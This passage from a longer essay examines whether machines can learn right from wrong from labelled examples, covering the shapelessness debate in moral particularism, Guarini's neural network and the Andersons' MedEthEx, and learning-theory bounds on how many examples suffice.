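The thesis that morality is shapeless is a more serious threat to premise 2. Tsu defines this as the claim that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no non-moral property in common. Killings, lies and thefts can all be wrong, for example, but on this view nothing unites wrong acts except that they are wrong. The thesis covers specific moral words such as "treacherous" and "pious" as well as "right" and "wrong".

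The thesis comes mainly from John McDowell, a philosopher who drew on both Aristotle and Wittgenstein. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he argued that a good person knows what to do on each occasion by seeing the situation in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he gave a reason why such principles might not be available. He held that if we listed all the acts that people correctly call cruel, and described them without moral words, there might be no way to group just those acts together in non-moral terms. Someone who had only the non-moral descriptions could then not extend the list to a new case.

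Tsu illustrates the idea with filial piety. An elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises this as an act of piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances and notice everything they have in common, yet not know why anyone would call them pious. To learn the word, he would have to learn how the people around him see things.

Wittgenstein's discussion of games makes the thesis more plausible. Tennis resembles baseball in one respect and baseball resembles some board game in another, but he thought no single property is shared by all games. If moral words are like "game", right acts may be connected only by overlapping similarities.

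Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that overlapping similarities are still a pattern. If games 1 and 2 share property F₁, games 2 and 3 share F₂, and games 3 and 4 share F₃, then all four have the property "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". Tsu worries that such properties are too easy to come by, since any four things share the property of being one of those four. But a learner can use "F₁ or F₂ or F₃" to classify anything it can examine for those properties, whereas "game 1, 2, 3 or 4" is no help with a fifth game.

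Shapelessness is also compatible with some kinds of generalism. W. D. Ross held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, with no fixed order of priority. Hooker points out that a follower of Ross can agree with particularists that permissible acts share nothing further that makes them permissible, and insist only that certain features always count for an act or always count against it. So particularists often cite the failure to find one formula behind all right acts, but that failure is not enough to show that the features of acts are no guide to their rightness.

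### The argument from learning

The best-known attack on shapelessness is the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). It is especially relevant to machines because it infers the existence of a pattern from the fact that people learn. With the technicalities removed, the reconstruction in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes roughly as follows:

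1. Two possible worlds that are alike in every non-moral way are alike morally.
2. So each complete non-moral description that makes an act right does so wherever it holds. We can join these descriptions into one long statement: if an act is N₁ or N₂ or N₃, and so on, it is right.
3. People use the word "right" competently, although they have met only a finite number of cases and the list may be infinite.
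4. They could do this only if N₁, N₂, N₃ and the rest have something in common that a finite mind can latch on to.
5. A true statement connecting that common element with rightness is a moral principle.

The conclusion is that there are true moral principles. Supervenience supports the first two steps, but they produce only an enormous list. Both sides agree that the list is not a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. The argument therefore depends on steps 3 and 4.

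Some philosophers doubt step 3. Tsu mentions experimental work suggesting that people may have no clear moral concepts, only a mix of dispositions to make incoherent judgments. If so, there is less competence for a pattern to explain. But it is hard to believe that people's moral judgments are totally incoherent, since people agree without hesitation about a great many easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to push a stranger downstairs for fun.

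Jackson, Pettit and Smith also have an argument that does not depend on learning. They take it as a platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. This is why we expect a defender of abortion who opposes infanticide to explain the difference, and why we ask people who condemn contraception as unnatural whether they also condemn spectacles. If right acts shared no non-moral pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that we apply "right" so consistently to those acts and to no others.

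### Dancy's reply and what a neural network would prove

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) responded to the charge that particularists cannot explain how anyone acquires moral concepts. The charge is based on the claims that we learn these concepts from instances, and that the instances must be similar in a way only a generalist can accept. Dancy argued that this inference is unsound.

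Dancy based part of his reply on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on concepts. Her subjects took less time to identify robins as birds than to identify penguins as birds. This suggests that we learn a concept through its typical members, by picking up properties such as flying and having feathers. A penguin counts as a bird because it has enough of these properties, even if no property belongs to every bird. Dancy thought we might learn "right" in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he needs some reason to think "right" is like "bird" in this respect.

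A prototype is also a pattern. Suppose a concept has five typical properties and a thing needs any three of them to fall under it. There are ten ways to choose three properties from five, so everything that falls under the concept has at least one of ten combinations, which we can list without using the word for the concept. Having at least one of these combinations is an "or" property of the kind that Jackson, Pettit and Smith had in mind. So prototypes show that we can learn a concept without finding a single shared property, but not that we can learn one without a pattern.

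Dancy also suggested that neural networks could help us understand how people classify situations without relying on principles. A strong generalist reply is that a trained network is a finite list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. If it gave the correct verdict on every new case from a non-moral description, the network itself would be a finite, non-moral specification of which acts are right. According to the shapelessness thesis, no such specification exists. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini 2010) uses networks trained on moral cases to question whether such networks fit Dancy's particularism.

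The rejoinder depends heavily on the network's input and accuracy. No real network is always correct, and one that gets most cases right shows only that those cases have a pattern. Ordinary English is also full of words like "betray", "bully" and "steal", and a program that reads them benefits from groupings that human speakers have already made. McDowell could accept that program's success, because he denied only that someone restricted to non-moral terms must be able to find the grouping. To refute him, a network would have to work from descriptions with the morally loaded words removed, or from something like raw video.

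A network's success would also count less against Dancy's view than against shapelessness. In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) identifies four requirements that Dancy sets for moral principles. They must determine the moral status of every act, explain that status, be learnable, and be able to guide action in new cases. A network's millions of weights might meet the first and last requirements, but they do not explain anything to us, and no person could learn them as a rule to live by. So Dancy could accept that a perfect network has found a pattern and still deny that it has found principles.

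Dancy prefers to compare moral knowledge with knowing the word "and". A competent speaker of English understands "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although "and" doesn't simply join two statements in either. Dancy thinks that speakers know a range of contributions the word can make, with no core meaning behind them, and that experienced moral judges know a similar range for a feature such as cruelty. Language models have learned to use "and" fluently in all these ways from text, without being given a definition. If knowing how cruelty matters is like knowing how to use "and", their success gives some support to premise 3.

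Chappell thinks Dancy's position still needs more regularity than Dancy admits. We can explain why a man passed out by saying that he inhaled chloroform, which travelled through his blood to his brain. If we said instead that he inhaled honey vapour, which travelled to his kidneys, a doctor would ask for further explanation, because honey doesn't do that. The chloroform explanation is complete only because chloroform usually works this way. Similarly, Chappell argues, it would be an astounding fluke if there were a reason against every killing of an innocent person but no general rule behind this.

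### Jade, defaults and exceptions

Tsu defends shapelessness by questioning whether competence requires a common element. One of his arguments, taken from the philosopher Jay Garfield, is that our minds are limited, so any pattern we grasp should be short and clear. Yet nobody has stated what all games have in common, let alone all right acts. Tsu thinks we may doubt that we grasp patterns too complex to put into words until someone explains how we could.

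This argument looks weak because a learner can use a regularity that nobody has stated. People recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and programs trained on photographs recognise faces using patterns that their designers cannot describe either. These examples do not prove that right acts share a regularity.

Tsu gives the example of jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition and sometimes look quite different. We apply the word to both and to nothing else, so consistent use doesn't require a single underlying property. All jade does share the property of being "jadeite or nephrite", but Tsu dismisses this as trivial and of no interest to defenders of principles, just as nobody would claim to have codified morality by showing that all thefts and killings are either thefts or killings.

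A program can still learn "jadeite or nephrite" as a pattern, provided its training includes enough examples of both. A program trained only on nephrite would have no basis for including jadeite. If wrong acts fall into a dozen unrelated kinds, a program will learn them all from examples of each, but if there are millions of unrelated kinds, no feasible set of examples will be enough, even though a pattern exists in the logical sense. Tsu himself observes that order and messiness come in degrees, and the degree of messiness matters most for machine learning.

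Tsu also appeals to research on defaults, generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies, but you drop the inference when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Moral knowledge may have this structure. For example, killing is wrong unless it is in self-defence, and killing in self-defence is wrong if the force is excessive. Tsu argues that defaults leave no room for a property common to all cases. That may be true of each default taken alone, but whether there is a pattern overall depends on the exceptions. Particularists suspect that the exceptions never end. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, hold that people can judge new situations reliably only if finitely many considerations matter and finitely many others can enable or defeat them in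 regular ways.

Holton shows that endless exceptions would be less disastrous than they sound. He defines particularism as the view that no finite set of finite principles gives the correct verdict on every act. Arithmetic has a similar limit, since Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all its truths and no falsehoods. Yet arithmetic isn't arbitrary, and children can learn it. Holton adds that each moral verdict could still follow from some finite set of true principles, even if no single set covers every verdict. If Holton's particularists are right, a trained program would fail somewhere because it is finite. It might still judge a great many cases correctly, but it might fail in unfamiliar ones, where moral intelligence matters most.

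### No run of examples tells a learner how to go on

Even if right acts have a pattern, a learner cannot identify it from examples alone. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly. When he passes 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Every number his teacher had checked fits the pupil's rule as well as ours. However many more examples we gave him, any finite number of them would also fit another deviant rule.

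Tsu uses the related example of "grue", a made-up word for things that look green if we examine them up to today and blue after that. Everything grue we have seen so far is also green. Someone could follow the grue rule consistently, although the things it covers would look blue from tomorrow on.

The same is true of moral examples, as the toy program showed earlier. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 kinds of case, and even if trainers label 31 of them, two complete sets of verdicts fit the labels. A learner can select one only because it is already built to favor some patterns over others, as the perceptron is by giving each feature a fixed weight.

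McDowell thought that human learners succeed because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They find the same things funny or outrageous, and they agree in many small ways about which things are similar. This is also a reply to step 4 of the argument from learning. People may judge new cases in the same way because they are alike, even if the acts they judge have no shape. Tsu accepts that the acts may still have a shape, but he thinks there is no longer a need to assume one.

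A generalist can answer that people must be reacting to something. If people with similar upbringings reliably condemn the same new acts, those acts share at least the non-moral property of provoking condemnation in such people. That property may be useless as a guide for someone who doesn't share the reactions, but it could be enough for a machine, because a program trained on many human judgments might learn to predict the reactions without having them. It would then have learned a pattern in people's reactions as much as in the acts. This would not satisfy anyone who believes that a whole society can be wrong about right and wrong.

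The rule-following problem is also not specific to morality, since it applies equally to colour words and addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that followers of Kant would have little to worry about if moral principles turned out to be no worse off than the basic rules of logic. Image classifiers face the problem too, yet they label new photographs well when their built-in tendencies suit the task. Success therefore depends on the learner's built-in tendencies as well as on the examples, but the problem does not rule out a machine learning right from wrong.

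### Pattern, principle and learning

People in this dispute often conflate three claims. The first is that there is a pattern, meaning that some finite procedure leads from non-moral descriptions to correct verdicts. The second is that people can state the pattern as a principle they could use. The third is that a learner can acquire the pattern from a feasible number of examples.

A usable principle of this kind requires a pattern, and so does learning that extends reliably to new cases. A pattern guarantees neither of them. Nor does a short statement make a pattern learnable. Cryptographers design ciphers with rules that fit on a page but whose output looks like noise to anyone who doesn't have the key, however many examples they study. Of the eight possible combinations, three are impossible because they include a usable principle or successful learning without a pattern. The other five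 have different consequences for machines:

| Is there a pattern? | Can people state it as a usable principle? | Can a learner get it from examples? | What follows for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Examples work, and so would written rules |
| yes | no | yes | Examples work where written rules fail |
| yes | yes | no | Programmers have to write the rules |
| yes | no | no | Neither method works |
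| no | no | no | Neither method works |

The machine-learning argument requires one of the first two rows to be true. It is therefore compatible with the particularist's claim that nobody will ever write morality down as a set of rules. Learning from examples would be most valuable if the second row is true, since it would succeed where generations of moral philosophers have failed. People who turn to machine learning because they have given up on moral rules can accept Dancy's claim about principles, but they can accept full shapelessness, the view that morality has no pattern at all, only if the program can borrow its groupings from human language or human reactions.

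The two sides of the original dispute are closer than they look. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the common element in right acts may be enormously complex, and Cullity notes that they are willing to accept that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against an act in another. Dancy thinks that something like a neural network could learn to classify moral cases. Both positions fit the second row, and their remaining disagreement is largely about whether a pattern that nobody can state should be called a principle.

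Human moral competence is good evidence that right and wrong have enough of a pattern for people to learn. It is weaker evidence that a program could learn the pattern from labelled cases, because children get much more than labels. A child learning what "cruel" means has been hurt and comforted, has seen other children cry, and has adults who explain and respond. If people generalise alike because of that experience, labels alone may not be enough for a machine, even where the pattern is real.

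## What did the first programs trained on moral cases learn?

If people learn a moral pattern that nobody can put into words, their brains must store it as something other than a list of rules. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1998 that the brain stores such patterns as a skill, in the strengths of the connections between its cells, and he defended the idea again in 2015. Within a decade of his proposal, researchers were training small programs on moral cases. Marcello Guarini trained neural networks, which store what they learn as numbers. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, used a method that produces a principle in plain words.

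### Churchland's map of moral space

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which is more or less active at any moment. We can plot the activity of two units on graph paper, with one axis for each, so that every pattern of activity is a single point. Twenty-four units need 24 axes, which nobody can picture, but the geometry is the same. The space of all these points is the network's state space. The more similar the activity that two cases produce, the closer together they lie in this space.

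Churchland's model was a network trained to recognise faces. Training gradually divided the state space of its middle layer into a region for faces and a region for everything else. The region for faces contained separate areas for men and women, with a small spot for each person the network had learned to recognise. Churchland suggested that the brain has a similar map of conduct, in which the region for bad acts contains smaller regions for acts such as lying, cheating and stealing. Each is centred on a typical example, which he called a prototype. Someone sees an act as a betrayal when it produces brain activity close enough to the prototype of betrayal.

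On this account, moral learning takes years of practice, and people have to learn simple skills before sophisticated ones. Churchland also thought that people in a moral argument are usually trying to move each other's brain activity towards a different prototype, and that they rarely argue by deduction from shared premises. When two people argue about abortion, for example, one may describe the fetus as a mindless clutch of cells and the other as a miniature person.

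Churchland drew part of his evidence from neurology. A patient known as Boswell had intact eyesight, but brain damage prevented him from recognising negative emotions in faces. When he looked at pictures of threatening scenes, he made up innocent explanations. This suggests that moral judgment depends partly on perception, but it does not show that the brain sorts acts by their distance from prototypes. Churchland called his moral map conjectural.

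The account also leaves unclear what makes one map better than another. Churchland thought that children in bad surroundings may learn the wrong prototypes very well. He compared moral progress to scientific progress because in both, people revise their ideas after living with the results. A program trained only on labels gets no feedback from the results of its verdicts, so it has no way to correct its teachers' map.

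### How Guarini's network read a case

According to *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), Guarini wanted to understand how people reason about ethics, rather than to equip machines for practical work. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes Guarini's first experiment, in which he trained a network on 22 cases. He labelled one of them, "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved", as permissible. He then tested the network on 38 more cases, and it classified them fairly well. But it could become biased for or against one sex unless the training set matched each case about Jack with the same case about Jill. Anyone who accepts universalizability knows that swapping the names can't change the verdict, but the network had to learn this from examples.

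His later network, the Moral Case Classifier, has 57 units: 8 for input, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one for output. Each case says who did what to whom, and may add one or more motives and consequences. The network reads "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" one phrase at a time:

1. The input units receive a list of eight numbers that stands for "Jill".
2. The 24 hidden units respond, and the network copies their activity into the context units.
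3. The input units receive the numbers for "kills". The hidden units now respond to this phrase together with the copied activity, so the network retains a trace of what it has already read.
4. The same thing happens with "Jack" and "in self-defence". By the end, the activity of the hidden units depends on the whole case.

The output unit then gives the verdict. The target is 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

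Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target output stayed at zero until the network had read the entire case. In subcase training, the network had to classify the case as it went along. Guarini reports that subcase training worked far better. Some networks that could not learn by straight training learned this way, and those that could learn either way always learned faster with subcases.

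A likely reason is that straight training gives the network contradictory targets. In the case "Jill kills Jack in self-defence, to defend the innocent; the lives of many innocents are saved", the words up to "in self-defence" could be a complete case with a target of 1. Straight training sets the target at zero at that point because more phrases are coming, but nothing in the input so far shows that the case will continue. Subcase training sets the target at 1 whether or not the case continues. It also corrects the network as soon as a phrase changes the verdict, whereas a single correction at the end doesn't indicate which phrase was responsible. The result fits Churchland's view that simple skills have to come first, although it concerns one small network and not human development.

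### A case on the wrong side of the line

The published runs used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die to be free of an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same reason. He was imitating a common reaction to Judith Jarvis Thomson's comparison of pregnancy after rape with being forcibly connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys. The training set had four cases of each kind and the test set had 33 of each, and the network classified all of them as he intended.

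Guarini then used principal component analysis to examine where the cases lay in the state space of the hidden units. This technique finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Along the first direction, all the permissible cases lay on one side and all the impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief from extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end.

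The network arranged the cases by similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts, although its training data didn't label which cases were similar. Guarini suggests that children may acquire a sense of similarity in a comparable way, since adults rarely teach it directly.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids being bedridden for nine months and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, in line with its training, but the case unexpectedly lay closer in the state space to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

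"Closer" here refers to Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group in relation to how widely the group is spread. Suppose one group is centred on 0 with a typical spread of 4, and another is centred on 10 with a typical spread of 1. A point at 6 is nearer the second centre by ordinary distance, 4 against 6. But it is only 6/4 = 1.5 spreads from the first centre and 4/1 = 4 spreads from the second, so by Mahalanobis distance it is nearer the first group. The general formula is

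D = √[(**x** − **m**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **m**)]

where **x** is the point, **m** is the centre of the group, and **S** is a table of how much the group varies along each axis and how the axes vary together.

It may seem contradictory for a case to lie nearer the permissible group and still get the verdict "impermissible". The explanation is that the network has separate weights for placing a case in the state space and for turning its position into a verdict. A simplified example with two invented axes, one for killing and one for the number of burdens lifted, shows how this can happen:

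| Case | Killing | Burdens lifted | Ordinary distance from Jill's case | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical permissible case | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | +2 |
| typical impermissible case | 1 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Jill's case | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The output score subtracts 4 for killing and adds 1 for each burden lifted. Jill's case is much closer to the permissible case, but its score is negative, so the verdict is "impermissible". Likewise, in Guarini's explanation, freedom from burdens outweighs killing in the layer that places the case, but the reverse is true in the layer that gives the verdict. He thinks something similar might happen in people who condemn an act but are open to changing their minds because it already resembles acts they accept.

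This possibility is interesting, but the evidence for it is slight. As Guarini describes it, the case combines one reason against the act with three in its favour, so it is weak evidence about killing to escape a burden in general. The result may also depend on how distance is measured. The Mahalanobis distance to a group shrinks as the group becomes more scattered, so the permissible cases might have been nearer simply because they were more varied. Guarini accepts that another measure may be better, and he knew of no experiments on which measure people use when they compare moral cases.

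### Separate features or indivisible wholes?

Guarini used the network to argue for contributory standards. On a strong version of such a standard, a feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount. He defends a weaker version, in which the direction stays the same but the amount can vary. For example, planning a killing in advance may make it worse in a bank robbery but less bad in a war of self-defence, because careful planning keeps the violence under control.

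To find out what each feature contributed, Guarini tested the network on incomplete cases. It classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible. He then replaced "kills" with a blank, encoded as numbers not used in training, and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted. The network classified this as permissible. Guarini concluded that killing counts against an act and freedom counts for it, even when both are present. He says that the network was never directly trained on cases like "Jill kills Jack", but subcase training could have supplied a verdict on those words as the beginning of a longer case, so the test on killing may be less independent of the training than it appears.

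Guarini argues against the idea that killing-to-escape-a-burden works as an indivisible whole. If it did, he says, it would be a mystery why Jill's case lay nearer the permissible cases than others with the same verdict, such as killing for money or revenge. He adds that a learner which treated every case as an indivisible whole could not generalise, because, like a lookup table, it would contain verdicts only for the cases it was trained on.

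These are good arguments against indivisible wholes, but Dancy's holism is more moderate. It allows a feature to count for or against an act by default, though the context can reverse or cancel this. Against this view, Guarini describes a large man stuck in the only exit from a cave. The people inside must kill him to get out. In a second version they only have to wound him gravely, and in a third they only have to ask him to try harder. Killing him seems morally much more like wounding him than like asking him. Guarini explains this by arguing that killing still counts against the act, even if saving the others outweighs it. If the rescue cancelled the wrongness of killing, the resemblance would be hard to explain.

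Dancy could agree about the cave and still insist that other features count for an act in some cases and against it in others. The network's results can't settle that question, because Guarini chose the labels it was trained on. In the examples he describes, self-defence always counts in favour of an act and revenge always counts against it, so unsurprisingly the network learned to treat each feature as counting the same way every time. A stricter test would include cases in which a feature reverses, like the stolen library book.

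In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini also questions whether Dancy's view can explain why moral similarity comes in degrees. Contributory standards offer an explanation, since each could describe one dimension along which cases are alike or different. For this purpose, he requires standards to be surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for people to use in reasoning.

In his 2006 paper on the first experiment, Guarini made a separate argument for principles, based on how people revise their moral verdicts. In the method of contrast cases, we compare two cases that differ in one important respect and ask whether that difference justifies treating them differently. Suppose someone permits letting a person die to escape a burden but condemns killing for the same reason. If the difference doesn't justify the two verdicts, one of them has to change. To defend both, the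 person has to claim that killing counts more heavily against an act than letting die does, which is a contributory standard. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate the role of certain kinds of principles.

The argument is more convincing about revising verdicts than about reaching them. A network can give different verdicts on two contrasting cases but have no way to describe the difference or indicate whether it matters. Wallach reports that the first network could not deduce a principle or explain its classifications, and that Guarini considered the ability to do so essential for more developed moral machines.

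### How much can 57 units show?

The Moral Case Classifier's inputs covered two people, two acts, six motives and eight consequences. With at most one motive and one consequence per case, that allows only 2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252 descriptions. Cases could combine several motives or consequences, so the real number was larger, and the network did generalise to combinations that were not in its training data. But it was never tested on a new kind of moral consideration, and Guarini had already left everything he thought irrelevant out of the descriptions.

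He gives an example of what this leaves out. Suppose one man rapes a woman and another enslaves someone. The descriptions of these acts may have no feature in common, yet we can see that both violate a person's autonomy. The network could not recognise this likeness if "autonomy" was not among the features in its training. It could learn the concept only from further training on new descriptions, whereas a person who learns it may suddenly see many old cases differently.

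Guarini acknowledges these limits and calls the network a "toy-like approximation" of fast, unreflective judgment. His results are still evidence for a modest version of premise 3. A program can learn from a few dozen labelled cases how several moral considerations combine, if someone has already identified the considerations and labelled the cases consistently.

### MedEthEx and the principle it found

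The Andersons wanted to be able to read what their program had learned. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which advises health workers whether to accept a mentally competent patient's refusal of a beneficial treatment or try to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx uses three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in medical ethics. They are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the program treats these as prima facie duties, each binding unless another duty outweighs it. An ethicist describes a case by how far each option would satisfy or violate each duty, and then says which option is right. There are 18 possible cases under this scheme, and the program was trained on four of them.

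MedEthEx learned that staff should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great benefit. For example, they should try again with a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic in a panic, but accept the refusal of a patient who has reflected for a long time on his religious beliefs.

The method is inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit its examples. Four invented cases are enough to show how it could reach this principle:

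| Is the refusal fully autonomous? | Harm if staff accept it | Benefit lost if staff accept it | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | severe | severe | accept |
| no | none | slight | accept |
| no | none | severe | challenge |
| no | slight | none | challenge |

The program can begin with the rule "always challenge", which is wrong about the first two cases. Requiring that the refusal is not fully autonomous excludes the first case, and requiring that the lost benefit is severe excludes the second. The rule still covers the third case but now misses the fourth, so the program adds an alternative, "or accepting the refusal would cause any harm". It applies the autonomy condition to this alternative too, because otherwise the rule would cover the first case again. The resulting rule fits all four verdicts and is the principle stated above.

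This result does not follow from the examples alone, because they include no case in which a patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous and would cause severe harm. The program covers such cases because its rule applies to "any harm" instead of "slight harm", which is sensible only if more harm never weakens the reason to challenge a refusal.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) generalises the approach, presenting a program that develops principles for any chosen domain through a dialogue with ethicists. In *Designing a Moral Machine*, Keats compares this to a philosophy professor's conversation with her students. He also describes the Andersons' earlier robot for reminding elderly people to take their medicine, which has to balance a patient's health against respect for the patient's choices.

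The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compared the system's judgments with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is evidence that the principles match expert opinion fairly well, but since ethicists also supply the training verdicts, it can't show that expert opinion is correct.

### What is gained and lost when the pattern can be read

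A critic can argue with the principle that MedEthEx found. She might object that "any harm" is too strict, since even a mild side effect would then justify pressing a frightened patient. The ethicists could then revise the principle or add a case. Guarini had to use blanks, statistical distances and much interpretation to find a comparable fault in the Moral Case Classifier, even though that network had only 57 units. A readable principle also lets the program give the patient or the doctor a reason for its advice.

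MedEthEx requires people to make many of the moral judgments before the program starts. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes an interface that guides the user in entering a new case. The user has to decide whether the patient's fear makes his refusal less than fully autonomous, which may be the hardest moral question in the case. Once the user has answered it and estimated the harm and benefit, applying the principle is easy. Guarini's network had much the same limitation, because people also supplied its features. But a larger network could in principle build features from ordinary descriptions, whereas the Andersons' method needs features that people can name and rate.

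The method also relies on ethicists agreeing about the relevant features and the right action in many particular cases, according to *GENETH*, a workshop paper on the same program. Such agreement is reasonable to expect for medication reminders, but much less so for abortion, the subject Guarini had in mind when he chose his cases. MedEthEx and GenEth suggest that in a domain as narrow as medication reminders, a moral pattern can be both learnable and easy to state. But success with three duties does not make it likely that a short principle exists for the whole of morality, and particularists deny that one does.

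Guarini suggests combining the two approaches by adding a second process that examines the network's state space and puts the standards it finds there into words. This would give the network's quick verdicts something like reasons. He warns that this process could make mistakes. People are sometimes surprised to find that the principles they profess do not match their verdicts, and a machine's stated principles could also fail to match its verdicts.

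## Can a learner fit every example and still go wrong?

MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising on refused treatment, found a rule that agrees with all four of its training cases. Other rules also agree with those four, and some would give terrible advice about the other fourteen cases. According to premise 3, a learning system can acquire the pattern in right and wrong from enough labelled examples. Whether this is true depends on how many examples are enough and what else a learner needs.

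### Is it the lie or the harm?

Suppose trainers collect a thousand cases in which one person tells another something. By chance, every lie in the collection hurts somebody and every true statement is harmless. The trainers label the lies wrong and the true statements permissible. "Lying is wrong" fits all thousand labels, but so does "harming people is wrong". The two rules disagree about someone who praises a friend's ugly scarf, which is a harmless lie, and about someone who truthfully tells a violent man where his wife is staying. At least two more rules fit the same labels:

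| Rule | Harmful lie (in training) | Harmless truth (in training) | Harmless lie (new) | Harmful truth (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is wrong | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Harming is wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| Either one is wrong | wrong | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Only harmful lies are wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | permissible |

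A program that adds up weights will settle on one of these rules without anyone choosing it. Suppose the weights for lying and harming both start at 0, and any total above 0 means "wrong". The first harmful lie scores 0, so the program raises both weights to 1. Harmful lies now score 2 and harmless truths score 0, which fits every label. The remark about the scarf scores 1, so the program labels it wrong. If the designer had set the cutoff at 1 instead of 0, the program would have learned the same weights and fitted the same labels, but it would have labeled the remark acceptable.

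Trainers could fix this by adding the scarf and the violent man to the examples. But they would first have to suspect that lying and harming don't always go together, and with more features there are far more combinations to consider. Ten yes-or-no features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. If the trainers label 1,000 of them correctly, there are still 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to judge the remaining 24. For any one of the 24, exactly half of those ways give the verdict "wrong", so a learner with no preference among rules would do no better than chance.

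Learners therefore need an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some rules over others. This is the mathematical counterpart of Wittgenstein's problem about following a rule. *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, a 2018 paper by Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues from the University of Waterloo, connects it with the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, so an algorithm that does better on some rules must do worse on others.

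Shaw and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that both classify every training point correctly. The true regions in their example surround a set of central points, much like Churchland's prototypes. One program assumes that categories are built around prototypes, and it makes far fewer mistakes on new points than the other, a general-purpose neural network. It does better because its bias happens to match how the researchers drew the regions. Nobody knows which bias matches morality. Shaw and colleagues mention the idea that neural networks work well because they favour the kinds of pattern that occur in nature, but they consider this much too vague to guarantee anything about moral actions.

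### How many examples are enough?

Learning theory has a precise answer for one kind of learner. It starts with a fixed list of rules and adopts any rule on the list that fits all its examples. The following number of examples is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of labelled examples, H is the list of rules, |H| is the number of rules on it, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε (epsilon) is the largest share of new cases we are willing to let the learner get wrong. A random sample may, by chance, be very unrepresentative, so δ (delta) is the largest risk we accept of ending up with a rule that gets more than ε of new cases wrong.

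To prove this, we call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than ε of all cases. A bad rule fits one randomly drawn example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

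Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05, and the list contains only conjunctions of the ten features, such as "an act is wrong if it deceives someone, causes harm and lacks consent". A conjunction can require, exclude or ignore each feature, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. The natural logarithm of 59,049 is about 10.99 and that of 1/0.05 is about 3.00, so the learner needs about 20 × 13.98, or 280 examples, which is far fewer than the 1,024 kinds of case.

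If we allow every possible rule, the list grows to 2¹⁰²⁴ rules and the formula gives 14,256 examples. That is almost fourteen times the number of kinds of case, so the trainers would do better to label each kind once, which would leave the program nothing to learn.

Trainers who choose their examples can use far fewer than 280. If they start with one wrong act and change its ten features one at a time, the verdict will change only for the features that matter. Eleven labels then identify the conjunction exactly. Guarini recommended this method of contrast cases, and it strongly supports premise 3, but it works only if the true rule is a conjunction and the trainers have listed the features that matter.

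The guarantee similarly depends on the true rule being on the list. Otherwise, there may be no rule on the list that fits all the examples, and the formula is then no use. Conjunctions cannot express "an act is wrong if it deceives or causes harm", and they cannot handle the stolen library book, where the theft reverses the significance of giving the book back. A longer list is more likely to include the true rule but requires more examples. If particularists are right about how messy morality is, the list would have to be extremely long.

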